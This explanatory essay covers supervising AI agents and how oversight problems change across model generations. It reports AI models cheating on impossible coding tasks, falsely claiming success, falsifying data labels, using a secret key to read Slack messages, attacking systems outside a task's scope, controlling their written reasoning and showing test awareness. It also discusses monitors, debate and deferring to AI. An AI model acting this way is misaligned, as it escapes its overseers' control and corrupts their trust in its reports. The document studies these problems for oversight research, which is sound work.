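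Dismissing an agent is useful only as a way to replace it. Threatening to dismiss it does not improve its work, and a new session with the same model will probably have the same weaknesses. A supervisor can also choose not to use an agent. Tomašev and colleagues point out that for critical work, a person may be cheaper than an agent that has to be checked closely.

### Accountability

Employees are accountable for their work, and most want to avoid having to explain a serious mistake. An agent can't be held accountable, so the responsibility stays with whoever delegated the work. Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as including responsibility and authority, not just splitting up a task. When agents delegate to other agents, somebody has to decide beforehand which person is responsible for the result.

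Making someone responsible for an agent's work does not ensure that they check it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, half of the developers required extra human review for high-risk changes, but only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

### What supervisors can do only with agents

Those logs are one of the best tools supervisors have. A harness can record every command an agent runs, whereas no manager has a full transcript of an employee's working day. Finding time to read the logs is difficult, and 58% of the developers in the survey found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. Logs are most useful after something has gone wrong, when the supervisor knows what to look for.

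Supervisors can also rerun a job under the same conditions, which they can't do with an employee, who would learn the task on the first attempt. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, each agent attempted the same task nine times, three times with each of three ways of supplying instructions. A supervisor could compare two versions of a brief in the same way, but would need a fair number of runs, because an agent's results vary by chance. If an agent succeeds in eight runs out of ten with one brief and five out of ten with another, chance could easily explain the difference.

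Restarting a session is just as simple. In the survey, 37% of developers often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. A new session drops the old one's mistaken assumptions, but also whatever the agent had worked out, and 25% of developers said they often lost progress when a session reset unexpectedly. Notes and files of lessons limit the loss if somebody first removes the mistaken assumptions from them.

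Finally, a supervisor can ask for many attempts and keep the best. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a problem each time, ten independent attempts will produce at least one solution 97% of the time. But a 30% success rate can also mean that the agent always solves three problems in ten and never solves the other seven, so extra attempts add nothing. Using different models or starting points helps in that case. The supervisor must also be able to tell which attempt succeeded, so the method works much better for tasks with clear success criteria.

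The verdicts below rest mostly on evidence from coding, and several rest on surveys and personal accounts more than on experiments.

| Tool | Verdict with agents |
|---|---|
| Briefs and plans | Work, and need more detail about limits than a colleague would |
| Check-ins | Work if the supervisor inspects evidence; weak if the agent only reports |
| Standing instructions | Work partly; automatic checks are more reliable |
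| New instructions partway through | Weak; a restart is often better |
| Autonomy in steps | Works for similar tasks; small trials can miss problems of scale |
| Second opinions | Weaker, because copies share blind spots; a different, capable model helps |
| Targets | Very powerful, and dangerous if the agent can satisfy them by cheating |
| Rewards and threats | Little effect to expect, as an agent has no pay or career at stake |
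| Track record | Weaker as a guide to harder tasks, and no incentive to the agent |
| Accountability | Stays with people |
| Hiring and dismissal | Replacement is easier, but the threat of dismissal is useless |
| Full logs | Stronger than with people, if somebody reads them |
| Identical reruns | Stronger; impossible with people |
| Fresh starts | Stronger, if useful lessons survive in notes |
| Many attempts | Stronger where someone can recognise the right answer |

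## Which supervision problems shrink and which grow as models improve

Much of the evidence on how agents behave comes from models that their developers have already replaced. A supervisor deciding which habits to build needs to know which problems the next model is likely to fix. The best way to judge this is to compare successive models on the same test, but such comparisons are scarce, partly because companies keep changing their tests. OpenAI, for example, revised several of its alignment tests within three weeks of publishing the first results for GPT-6 Astra.

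### Cheating and false claims of success

An impossible programming task is a good test of honesty, because a model can only appear to succeed by cheating or lying. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own documents, which report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%. They add that this behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder.

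Anthropic has figures for several Claude models on impossible coding tasks, with and without an instruction not to cheat.

| Model | Cheated, no special instruction | Cheated, with an instruction not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Without the instruction, Opus 4.7 cheated as often as Opus 4.5. It cheated less than Opus 4.5 only when a supervisor forbade cheating. Every figure is a multiple of 2.5 points, so each may come from as few as 40 attempts. With samples that small, the fall from 37.5% to 12.5% is probably real, but the fall from 25% to 12.5% could be chance.

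Telling a model not to cheat doesn't always help. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, also covers impossible tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. Opus 4.6 cheated on 24.0% of these with a neutral prompt and 31.6% when told not to cheat. Mythos Preview cheated on 13.3% and 3.8%, respectively. A supervisor who relies on a written rule should therefore check that it works on the model in use.

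OpenAI's models got worse and then better at reporting their work honestly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.4 lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 7% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 29%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra on coding tasks that OpenAI chose to tempt models into dishonesty. These are different tests, so their results can't be combined into one series. If GPT-5.6 Sol was about as dishonest as GPT-5.5, Astra would only be back to about GPT-5.4's level.

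The largest fall in misbehaviour came in a test that resembles alignment research. In Apollo's simulated study of AI welfare, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. But Apollo does not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that it is well aligned. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and in 41% of samples Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5.

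Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than it had in any other public model on the same harness. The estimated time horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, over 270 hours if it counts them as successes, and 71 hours if it discards them. The last estimate has a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. Based on other evidence, it thinks the model is not far ahead of its rivals.

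Whether cheating counted as failure or success had mattered much less for GPT-5.4. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news summary by Smith that deserves some caution, puts the model's horizon at 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and 13 hours if it counts as success. The ratio between the two figures grew from about 2 for GPT-5.4 to more than 20 for the newer model. Some of that growth is an artefact, because METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons as long as 270 hours. Still, a supervisor who judged agents by their raw scores would have made a much larger error with the newer model.

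### Keeping within limits

OpenAI ran the same tests on GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. In the table below, the first five rows show problems that shrank and the last two show problems that grew.

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a way round a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Retried or evaded after a reviewing model blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
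| Caused a harmful or unauthorised outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Did something seriously wrong in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Showed awareness of a test in its reasoning, in the same coding simulation | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Controlled how it wrote its reasoning when instructed to | 16.1% | 60.9% |

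The office rows suggest that instructions on when to ask permission may matter less as models improve. These instructions removed more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's bad outcomes but hardly changed Astra's rate, because Astra already behaved about as well without them.

OpenAI's coding simulation took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past sessions and had each model take the next turn. A monitoring program flagged 73 serious cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Astra. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and keys, but less often for most other kinds of behavior.

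Progress has been uneven. OpenAI reported at GPT-5.6's release that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Astra then improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, got worse again. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's release, planned for October, because the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose its actions.

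The reason may be that developers want agents both to finish their work and to stay within limits, and these goals conflict. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing what it started, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An agent that stops at the first error causes little trouble but finishes little work. The persistence that helps it get past a broken test can also lead it to break a rule. More capable models won't automatically resolve this conflict.

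The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite trend from OpenAI's tests. In its simulated cybersecurity exercises, agents attacked software outside the scope of their task in 0% of runs with GPT-5.5, 6.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2% with Astra, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5.

Both sets of results could be right. The institute counted completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness, so a weaker model might try just as often and fail. The exercises were also very hard, and Astra sometimes noticed that they were simulations. OpenAI describes a related experiment by the institute in which a clearer instruction made a large difference. Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they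 ruled it out more explicitly.

Anthropic has found a similar problem in its own models. In four incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems outside the exercise. Anthropic has studied the first three in depth and attributes them partly to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on. Claude Mythos 5, for example, kept concluding that its surroundings were simulated despite strong signs that they were real.

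Anthropic found that biased reasoning has generally declined across its released models since the Claude 4 series, with the lowest rates in Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 was an outlier. In a simulated version of its incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave in a real one.

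Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed a risk of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. It has since added one but expects other gaps remain. A declining average therefore gives a supervisor limited reassurance, because the particular model they work with may be the outlier.

### Whether people can still read the reasoning

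Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude repeatedly called the real internet a simulation in its written reasoning. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said they were. A new monitor that Anthropic tried on the Mythos 5 record made the same mistake when it concluded from the model's reasoning that no real harm was taking place.

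Supervisors and monitors rely on this reasoning, called the chain of thought, which a model writes for itself before it answers or acts. It can reveal an intention that doesn't show in the finished work, but it is only useful if the model can't easily control what it reveals. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that, in tests, 13 reasoning models could not reliably follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lower case. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) presented this as a win for safety.

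Later models followed instructions about their reasoning more often. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process), GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model that OpenAI added later in September, followed them 23.2% of the time. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra a history question and asked it to think about anything else. Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk, and it still gave the right answer.

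That example is less alarming than it looks, because a model that already knows the answer doesn't need to reason about it. OpenAI also gave its models difficult mathematics puzzles to solve secretly while they worked on software, and they could not do so without a monitor noticing. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning that a task requires. But Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. The AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of the tasks a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. As that length grows, monitors have fewer chances to read a model's reasoning.

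Astra's reasoning also revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's when nobody had asked it to hide anything, mostly because Astra wrote less. Some of the difference remained when OpenAI compared passages of equal length. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning contained what looked like an independent rationale. But Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion's influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

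Astra's actions have become easier to read even as its reasoning has become harder. A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, and a sensitive monitor that saw the full record caught nearly all the sabotage that OpenAI instructed Astra to commit. Actions are less useful for supervising alignment research because, as OpenAI points out, if a model deliberately did poor work on a safety experiment, its actions could look just like an honest failure.

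OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not reward or penalise the reasoning directly, and that Astra's new architecture is not responsible for the greater control. Fortune (2026) reports that several outside experts worried that other companies might take the architecture's technique further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI says it will not accept further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it has not published the limit.

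The decline also makes one of the improvements in OpenAI's table less certain, because OpenAI used the models' reasoning to judge whether they had misbehaved in the coding simulation. If, to use invented figures, its monitor caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the 73 flags would represent about 91 real cases and the 34 flags 85, so almost all of the apparent improvement would vanish. Nobody has reported such a large drop in this simulation. Astra's perfect score on the test of blocked commands is firmer evidence, because that test does not depend on reading reasoning in the same way.

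### What supervisors learn when the agent does the work

A supervisor's own skill also affects how many errors get through. No published study seems to have measured how this effect changes from one generation of models to the next, so the evidence consists of single experiments.

The most relevant study is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, which Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published with Anthropic in January 2026. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete tasks with or without an AI assistant, using a Python library that was new to them. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant. Those who had used it for the tasks averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which is the skill a supervisor needs most. The assistant users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

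People who asked the assistant for explanations did better on the quiz than people who had it write their code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so keener learners may simply have been the ones who asked for explanations. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, students with an agent also learned less.

Both studies measured learning over a short period, so neither shows that an experienced researcher loses skills by delegating for a year, although this seems likely for skills that need regular practice. A better model could teach well if its user wanted to learn. But better models give supervisors fewer reasons to do the work themselves, and many developers in METR's second trial were already holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Researchers could measure how better models affect learning by giving the same tasks and quiz to new groups of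 programmers with each generation of models.

### Fewer errors that are harder to find

These trends come together in a simple calculation:

undetected errors = outputs × errors per output × share of errors missed

Suppose a supervisor reviews 100 outputs containing 20 errors and catches 90% of them, leaving 2. A newer agent produces 1,000 outputs containing 50 errors, and the supervisor catches 60% of them, leaving 20. The agent's error rate has fallen from 20% to 5%, but ten times as many errors get through, and the rate of undetected errors is still 2 per 100 outputs. To leave only 2 errors among the 1,000 outputs, the supervisor would have to catch 96% while reviewing ten times as many outputs.

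The share of errors a supervisor catches can fall from 90% to 60% without her becoming careless if training mainly removes the errors reviewers can see, as Bowkis and colleagues expect. Suppose 1,000 outputs initially contain 180 errors she always spots and 20 she never spots. If training removes five-sixths of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones, 1,000 outputs then contain 30 visible errors and 20 hidden ones. She still catches all 30 visible errors, but they are now only 60% of the total.

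If she also checks less carefully because she rarely finds errors, and misses a third of the visible ones, 30 errors get through instead of 20.

The share of errors a supervisor catches depends on whether hidden errors decline as fast as visible ones. If training had cut both kinds by the same proportion, the 1,000 outputs would contain 45 visible errors and 5 hidden ones, and the supervisor would still catch 90% of them. But errors in arguments that no reviewer can follow are unlikely to decline as fast as visible ones.

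METR's study of maintainers is the closest thing to a measurement across model generations. It compared automated tests, which are a quick check, with the more careful judgement of maintainers. Over five models released between 2024 and 2025, the share of code changes that passed the tests rose about 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the share maintainers would accept. If that difference is real, faults the tests miss were shrinking more slowly than faults they catch. METR calls the evidence weak, and counting only the models that were the best available at their release reduces the difference to 4.1 points, well within the noise.

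In this series of models, the most serious hidden faults became more common and then gave way to milder ones. Many more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes passed the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but more also passed without fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many outright failures were replaced by working code of poor quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality. The study can't show what happened to faults that the maintainers also missed.

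A decline in visible misbehaviour is also ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because a company that notices such behaviour would probably notice something worse. It said it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Astra, released about ten weeks after METR's report, misbehaved less in OpenAI's tests, but it also showed more awareness of being tested, and its written reasoning revealed less.

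Some real improvement in Astra's behaviour is likely. OpenAI built several of its tests after it had finished training the model, so Astra could not have practised on them. But METR thinks pre-release evaluations cannot establish whether a model has only become better at evading monitors, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems. Anthropic has agreed to give METR broad access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

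## What changes when the agent knows more than its supervisor

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from supervisors who could have done most of the work themselves. Hashimoto could rebuild his data model by hand, Schwartz could check every step of his calculation, and METR's maintainers knew their own projects well. A sceptic can say that when these supervisors succeeded, they relied on an advantage they are going to lose. They knew what a good answer looked like and could do the job themselves if all else failed.

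The measurements have the same limit. To count the errors that reviewers miss, an experimenter has to know which answers are wrong. Yang and colleagues used bugs that a person had eventually found, and Kirgis and colleagues relied on graders who had already answered the questions. These error rates describe work that somebody understood, so they don't show how often people accept a wrong argument that none of its readers can understand. Studies of today's supervisors would therefore be a poor guide to managing superhuman researchers, who would know more than the people checking their work.

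Supervision methods that work now may stop working once agents know more than their supervisors, but the problems already found will probably remain. A supervisor who stops looking closely after fifty approvals, or who has 117 papers to read, will not supervise better just because the agent is cleverer.

This gap has also begun to appear. In October 2026 OpenAI published a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved question about prime numbers. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a person who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. If the result holds, the model that found it is better at solving such problems than almost anyone who might supervise it.

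### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The Riemann result was one of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October, all produced by a model it had not made public. They fall into 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes its consequences or alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so it published results on about one in eleven. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

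Some of the results came with a proof in Lean, the language that Kim Morrison used to check Knuth's proof, but sources differ on how many. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives about 42% of the main results, citing OpenAI's repository, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives about a third. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* quotes an OpenAI representative as saying that the company published about half without full verification. The sources may be counting different things, and OpenAI has promised to add more Lean proofs over time. On any of these counts, roughly half the results or more depended on human readers to check them.

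Within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting statements. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722, but hardly anyone had had time to read the papers, so the true share with errors is probably higher. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspects people will find more errors. Reports differ on who caught the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg reports OpenAI's claim that its own audit found it. The answer affects how far to trust the company's checks on the rest.

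Reading the papers has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a formal proof specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of summaries overwhelming.

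Mathematicians who looked at individual papers disagreed about their quality. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he read cited other people's work better than earlier AI papers did. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the papers to be correct or repairable and a few to contain serious errors.

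*Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that a senior colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the solution. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". Lee then asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, and its reply described the paper as a serious hallucination. Neither reaction shows whether the proofs are right, because an editor may reject a correct proof that he cannot follow, and a weaker model may do the same with a stronger model's proof.

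Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, because open science works that way. The failures would help readers judge the unverified papers. If OpenAI's checkers had rejected most of the proofs the model presented as correct, readers should be much more suspicious of the ones nobody has checked yet.

### Why a machine-checked proof helps a weaker judge

A referee reading an ordinary proof has to follow each step, fill in the ones the writer thought obvious, and resist being impressed. In a formal proof, the writer breaks the argument into steps so small that a computer can check each one. If a step does not follow, the check fails, however brilliant or persuasive the agent that wrote it. Quanta Magazine describes the aim as removing expertise and persuasion from the process.

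A supervisor can check a proof written in Lean without following the argument. She has to run the check and make sure that the file contains no extra assumptions and no uses of "sorry", a keyword that tells Lean to accept a step without proof. She also has to read the theorem's statement and definitions and decide whether they express what she meant. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that when OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, its files listed twelve main statements, so anyone checking the translation into Lean could read those instead of 249 pages.

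The method also works on arguments too long for anyone to read. In September 2026 Anthropic's agents took 11 days to produce a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. By November Anthropic could do it in 30 hours. The September proof has about 13 million lines of code. At 500 lines an hour, reading it would take 26,000 hours, or about 13 working years, yet experts accepted it. The same method can find errors in mathematics written by people. When the start-up Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to tens of thousands of pages, it reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

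Lean checks that a proof is valid, but not that the statement is the intended one. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 gives 0. An agent could therefore give a valid proof that a − b is never negative, although this is false in ordinary arithmetic. An expert would notice the problem in a one-line statement, but it is much harder to notice in a statement that relies on hundreds of new definitions. An agent working to get its file accepted also has a reason to choose convenient definitions.

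Lean also does not show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level example. They wanted to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and wrote a proof that factorises it as

(x − 1)(x + 1)²

This factorisation is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, where the original expression gives 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the bad proof into Lean, and it returned a valid proof using the correct factors. The theorem is true, but the successful check does not mean the written proof is correct.

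They found the same kind of mismatch in a much more important proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a written proof that it can and a Lean version of the proof. One step in the written proof controls the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function. The Lean version needs five, so it proves a weaker claim by a slightly different route. Elsewhere the two versions reach different bounds by different arguments.

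Bastounis and colleagues say only that the Lean code gives no assurance about the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. GPT-6 Astra itself pointed out the missing derivative, in under four minutes, after the researchers told it they suspected a mistranslation. An assistant might find fault because a user expects it to, but GPT-6 Astra cited particular lines, which the researchers could check.

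The paper also contains a theorem that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That is the problem of deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop, which no program can solve for all cases. The theorem is about all possible texts and does not rule out a careful person translating one paper correctly.

Even when a theorem is stated correctly and the proof matches the statement, mathematicians still want to know why it is true. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that the independent group of mathematicians that advises on such releases called OpenAI's October publication the beginning of human understanding, not its completion. People can use a theorem without that understanding, but they probably need it to decide what to work on next.

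Alignment research can use formal proof only where it has a statement worth proving. Nobody knows how to write "this model is not secretly pursuing its own goals" as a theorem about a network with billions of weights. If an agent offered such a theorem, the hard part would be judging whether its definitions were right, which is the kind of fuzzy task that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. Formal proof may still make some of the software around an AI system safer, since it is far easier to write a specification for a program that limits what an agent can access.

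### Experiments with a gap made on purpose

Researchers can study weak supervision by choosing a judge who knows less than the system being judged, while keeping the right answers themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI began one line of this work in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained GPT-4 on labels, many of them wrong, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With a method that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It did much better than its teacher but worse than it could have with correct labels. The study's simple methods did poorly at judging chatbot replies, the problem that Anthropic's agents took up in April 2026.

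Another approach is to help the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about long stories that the judges could not read. Two copies of a stronger model, which had read the story, argued for different answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one, and weaker models acting as judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. Debate therefore eliminated 70% of the human judges' errors and a little over half of the models' errors.

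That is a large gain, but these judges lacked information, not ability. The debaters could quote the story and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so the judges could check part of the dispute directly. A research supervisor usually has access to all the files but cannot tell what they mean. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested both situations in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. When the judge could not see the source text, debate produced better answers than the judge gave alone. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but reasoned less well, the results were mixed.

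A third experiment tested how well people evaluate answers without help. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to win the approval of human judges, then had people with limited time evaluate the answers. The training made the models more convincing but not more often right. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. This is direct evidence for the mechanism that Bowkis and colleagues describe, though the models are old and the judges had only minutes.

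In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how oversight weakens as the gap between supervisor and agent widens. They had models of different strengths play games in which one side tries to deceive the other, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. They then calculated that a chain of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger system, would succeed across a 400-point gap 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in finding planted backdoors in code and 9.4% in a simulated conflict. The games are simple and the stronger side is always trying to win, so these figures describe oversight of a hostile agent, not an honest one that makes mistakes.

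Help from AI narrowed the gap in these experiments, sometimes by a lot, but never closed it. It worked best when the helpers could reduce the dispute to a fact the judge could check. The formal proofs are the extreme case, and few questions in safety research are like them.

### Problems that arise only once the agent is ahead

A supervisor who can't follow a less able agent's argument can usually assume the argument is flawed. She can't safely assume this when the agent is more able than she is, which leaves her three poor options. She can reject the argument and perhaps lose a correct idea, accept it on trust, or ask for a simpler version, which may be less accurate or may not exist.

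Physicists face this choice over another OpenAI result. In October, the company announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework that underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI has not published the 1,147-page proof, and a committee of five physicists has said it "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before publication.

OpenAI handled a computer science result from the same month more openly. Its model claimed to disprove the exponential time hypothesis, which would limit how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. Three specialists are leading the check, and two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI released the text and a Lean version at once, at their request. This is a good arrangement, but it depends on a few people who are almost uniquely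 qualified. A company can't assemble such a committee for each of several hundred results, and for some questions there may be nobody qualified to serve.

Choosing what to work on gets harder too. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI thought of some of the questions its model answered, because the questions were so specific or ran against what experts believed, and suggested that the model was setting its own problems. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. Buzzard could say which of 30 number-theory papers mattered because he knows the field. If an agent proposes a direction in alignment that no expert would have considered, neither the experts' lack of interest nor the agent's recommendation is strong evidence of whether it is worth pursuing. A funding body can wait ten years to see which grants succeeded, but a company about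 to train its next model probably can't wait that long.

If an agent understands the work better than anyone checking it, it could do less than its best or mislead its supervisors without their noticing.

Supervisors have mostly learned from failures they survived. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its three papers with some embarrassment. Griffin's point that nobody can safely try out a superintelligence is stronger here, because a supervisor who cannot reverse a failure may also not recognise it. Many favourable studies offer only limited reassurance if they could all share one flaw. People can still test supervision on smaller gaps between supervisor and agent, as in the experiments with weak judges, but somebody has to decide how closely those tests resemble the real case.

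### Handing decisions to agents that are barely capable enough

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, accepts that people will eventually be unable to check the important work. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, he asks when they should stop trying and let the agents decide. By deferring, he means having AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, dealing with dangers from elsewhere, and making strategic decisions. People would then no longer have a reliable way to stop a badly misaligned system. He thinks deferring in a hurry is hugely risky and would much rather people bought time, but he wants a plan in case they don't.

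He sets demanding conditions for the agents:

- They are not scheming or trying to gain power. Greenblatt considers this a large part of the difficulty but mostly treats it as a separate problem.
- They try as hard on work that nobody can check as a committed person would.
- They match the best human experts at safety research, at strategic decisions and at reasoning well where feedback is poor.
- They stay this way through the equivalent of decades of work, including while they learn more about their own situation.
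- They remain open to correction by some group of people, who keep the decisions about how the world should be governed in the long run.

Greenblatt hopes for what he calls a "Basin of Good Deference", in which agents that start out good enough make the next generation better aligned and wiser, so that small initial faults shrink. If the first agents fall outside this basin, their faults could grow instead. He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but says it is unclear how it works or how easy it is to reach.

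He recommends handing over to agents that are only slightly more capable than they need to be. People can oversee such agents more easily during training, and he expects them to be less likely to scheme. They also do less harm if somebody steals or misuses them. He admits that smarter agents would work faster, but thinks this matters little. Suppose people need three months to make the handover safe, and the agents then face work that would take people ten months. Agents 20 times as fast as people would finish it in about two weeks, and agents 500 times as fast would finish in under a day. The whole process would take about three and a half months with the slower agents and three with the faster ones, so the faster agents would save only about two weeks and be more dangerous.

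Before any of this, developers would have to test the agents. Greenblatt would have them first rule out anything that could make the tests badly misleading, such as an agent that pretends to be aligned or behaves differently because it knows it is in a test. They would then build tests of judgement and good faith, some of which would have to show that good behaviour on checkable work carries over to work that nobody can check. They would use these tests to improve the agents, without training them merely to pass.

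The weakest part of Greenblatt's argument is the step from test results to real use. Clymer's plan depends on the same step, and the doubts that Bowkis and colleagues raise about it apply here too. Greenblatt assumes that once scheming and sabotage are dealt with, ordinary changes between testing and use will not make good tests highly misleading. He also says that reaching the required standard might be hard even with nearly perfect tests. He expects evidence to settle many of today's disputes among experts once there is enough labour to collect it. That may be true of empirical disputes, but it is less convincing for the conceptual ones that Carlsmith singles out.

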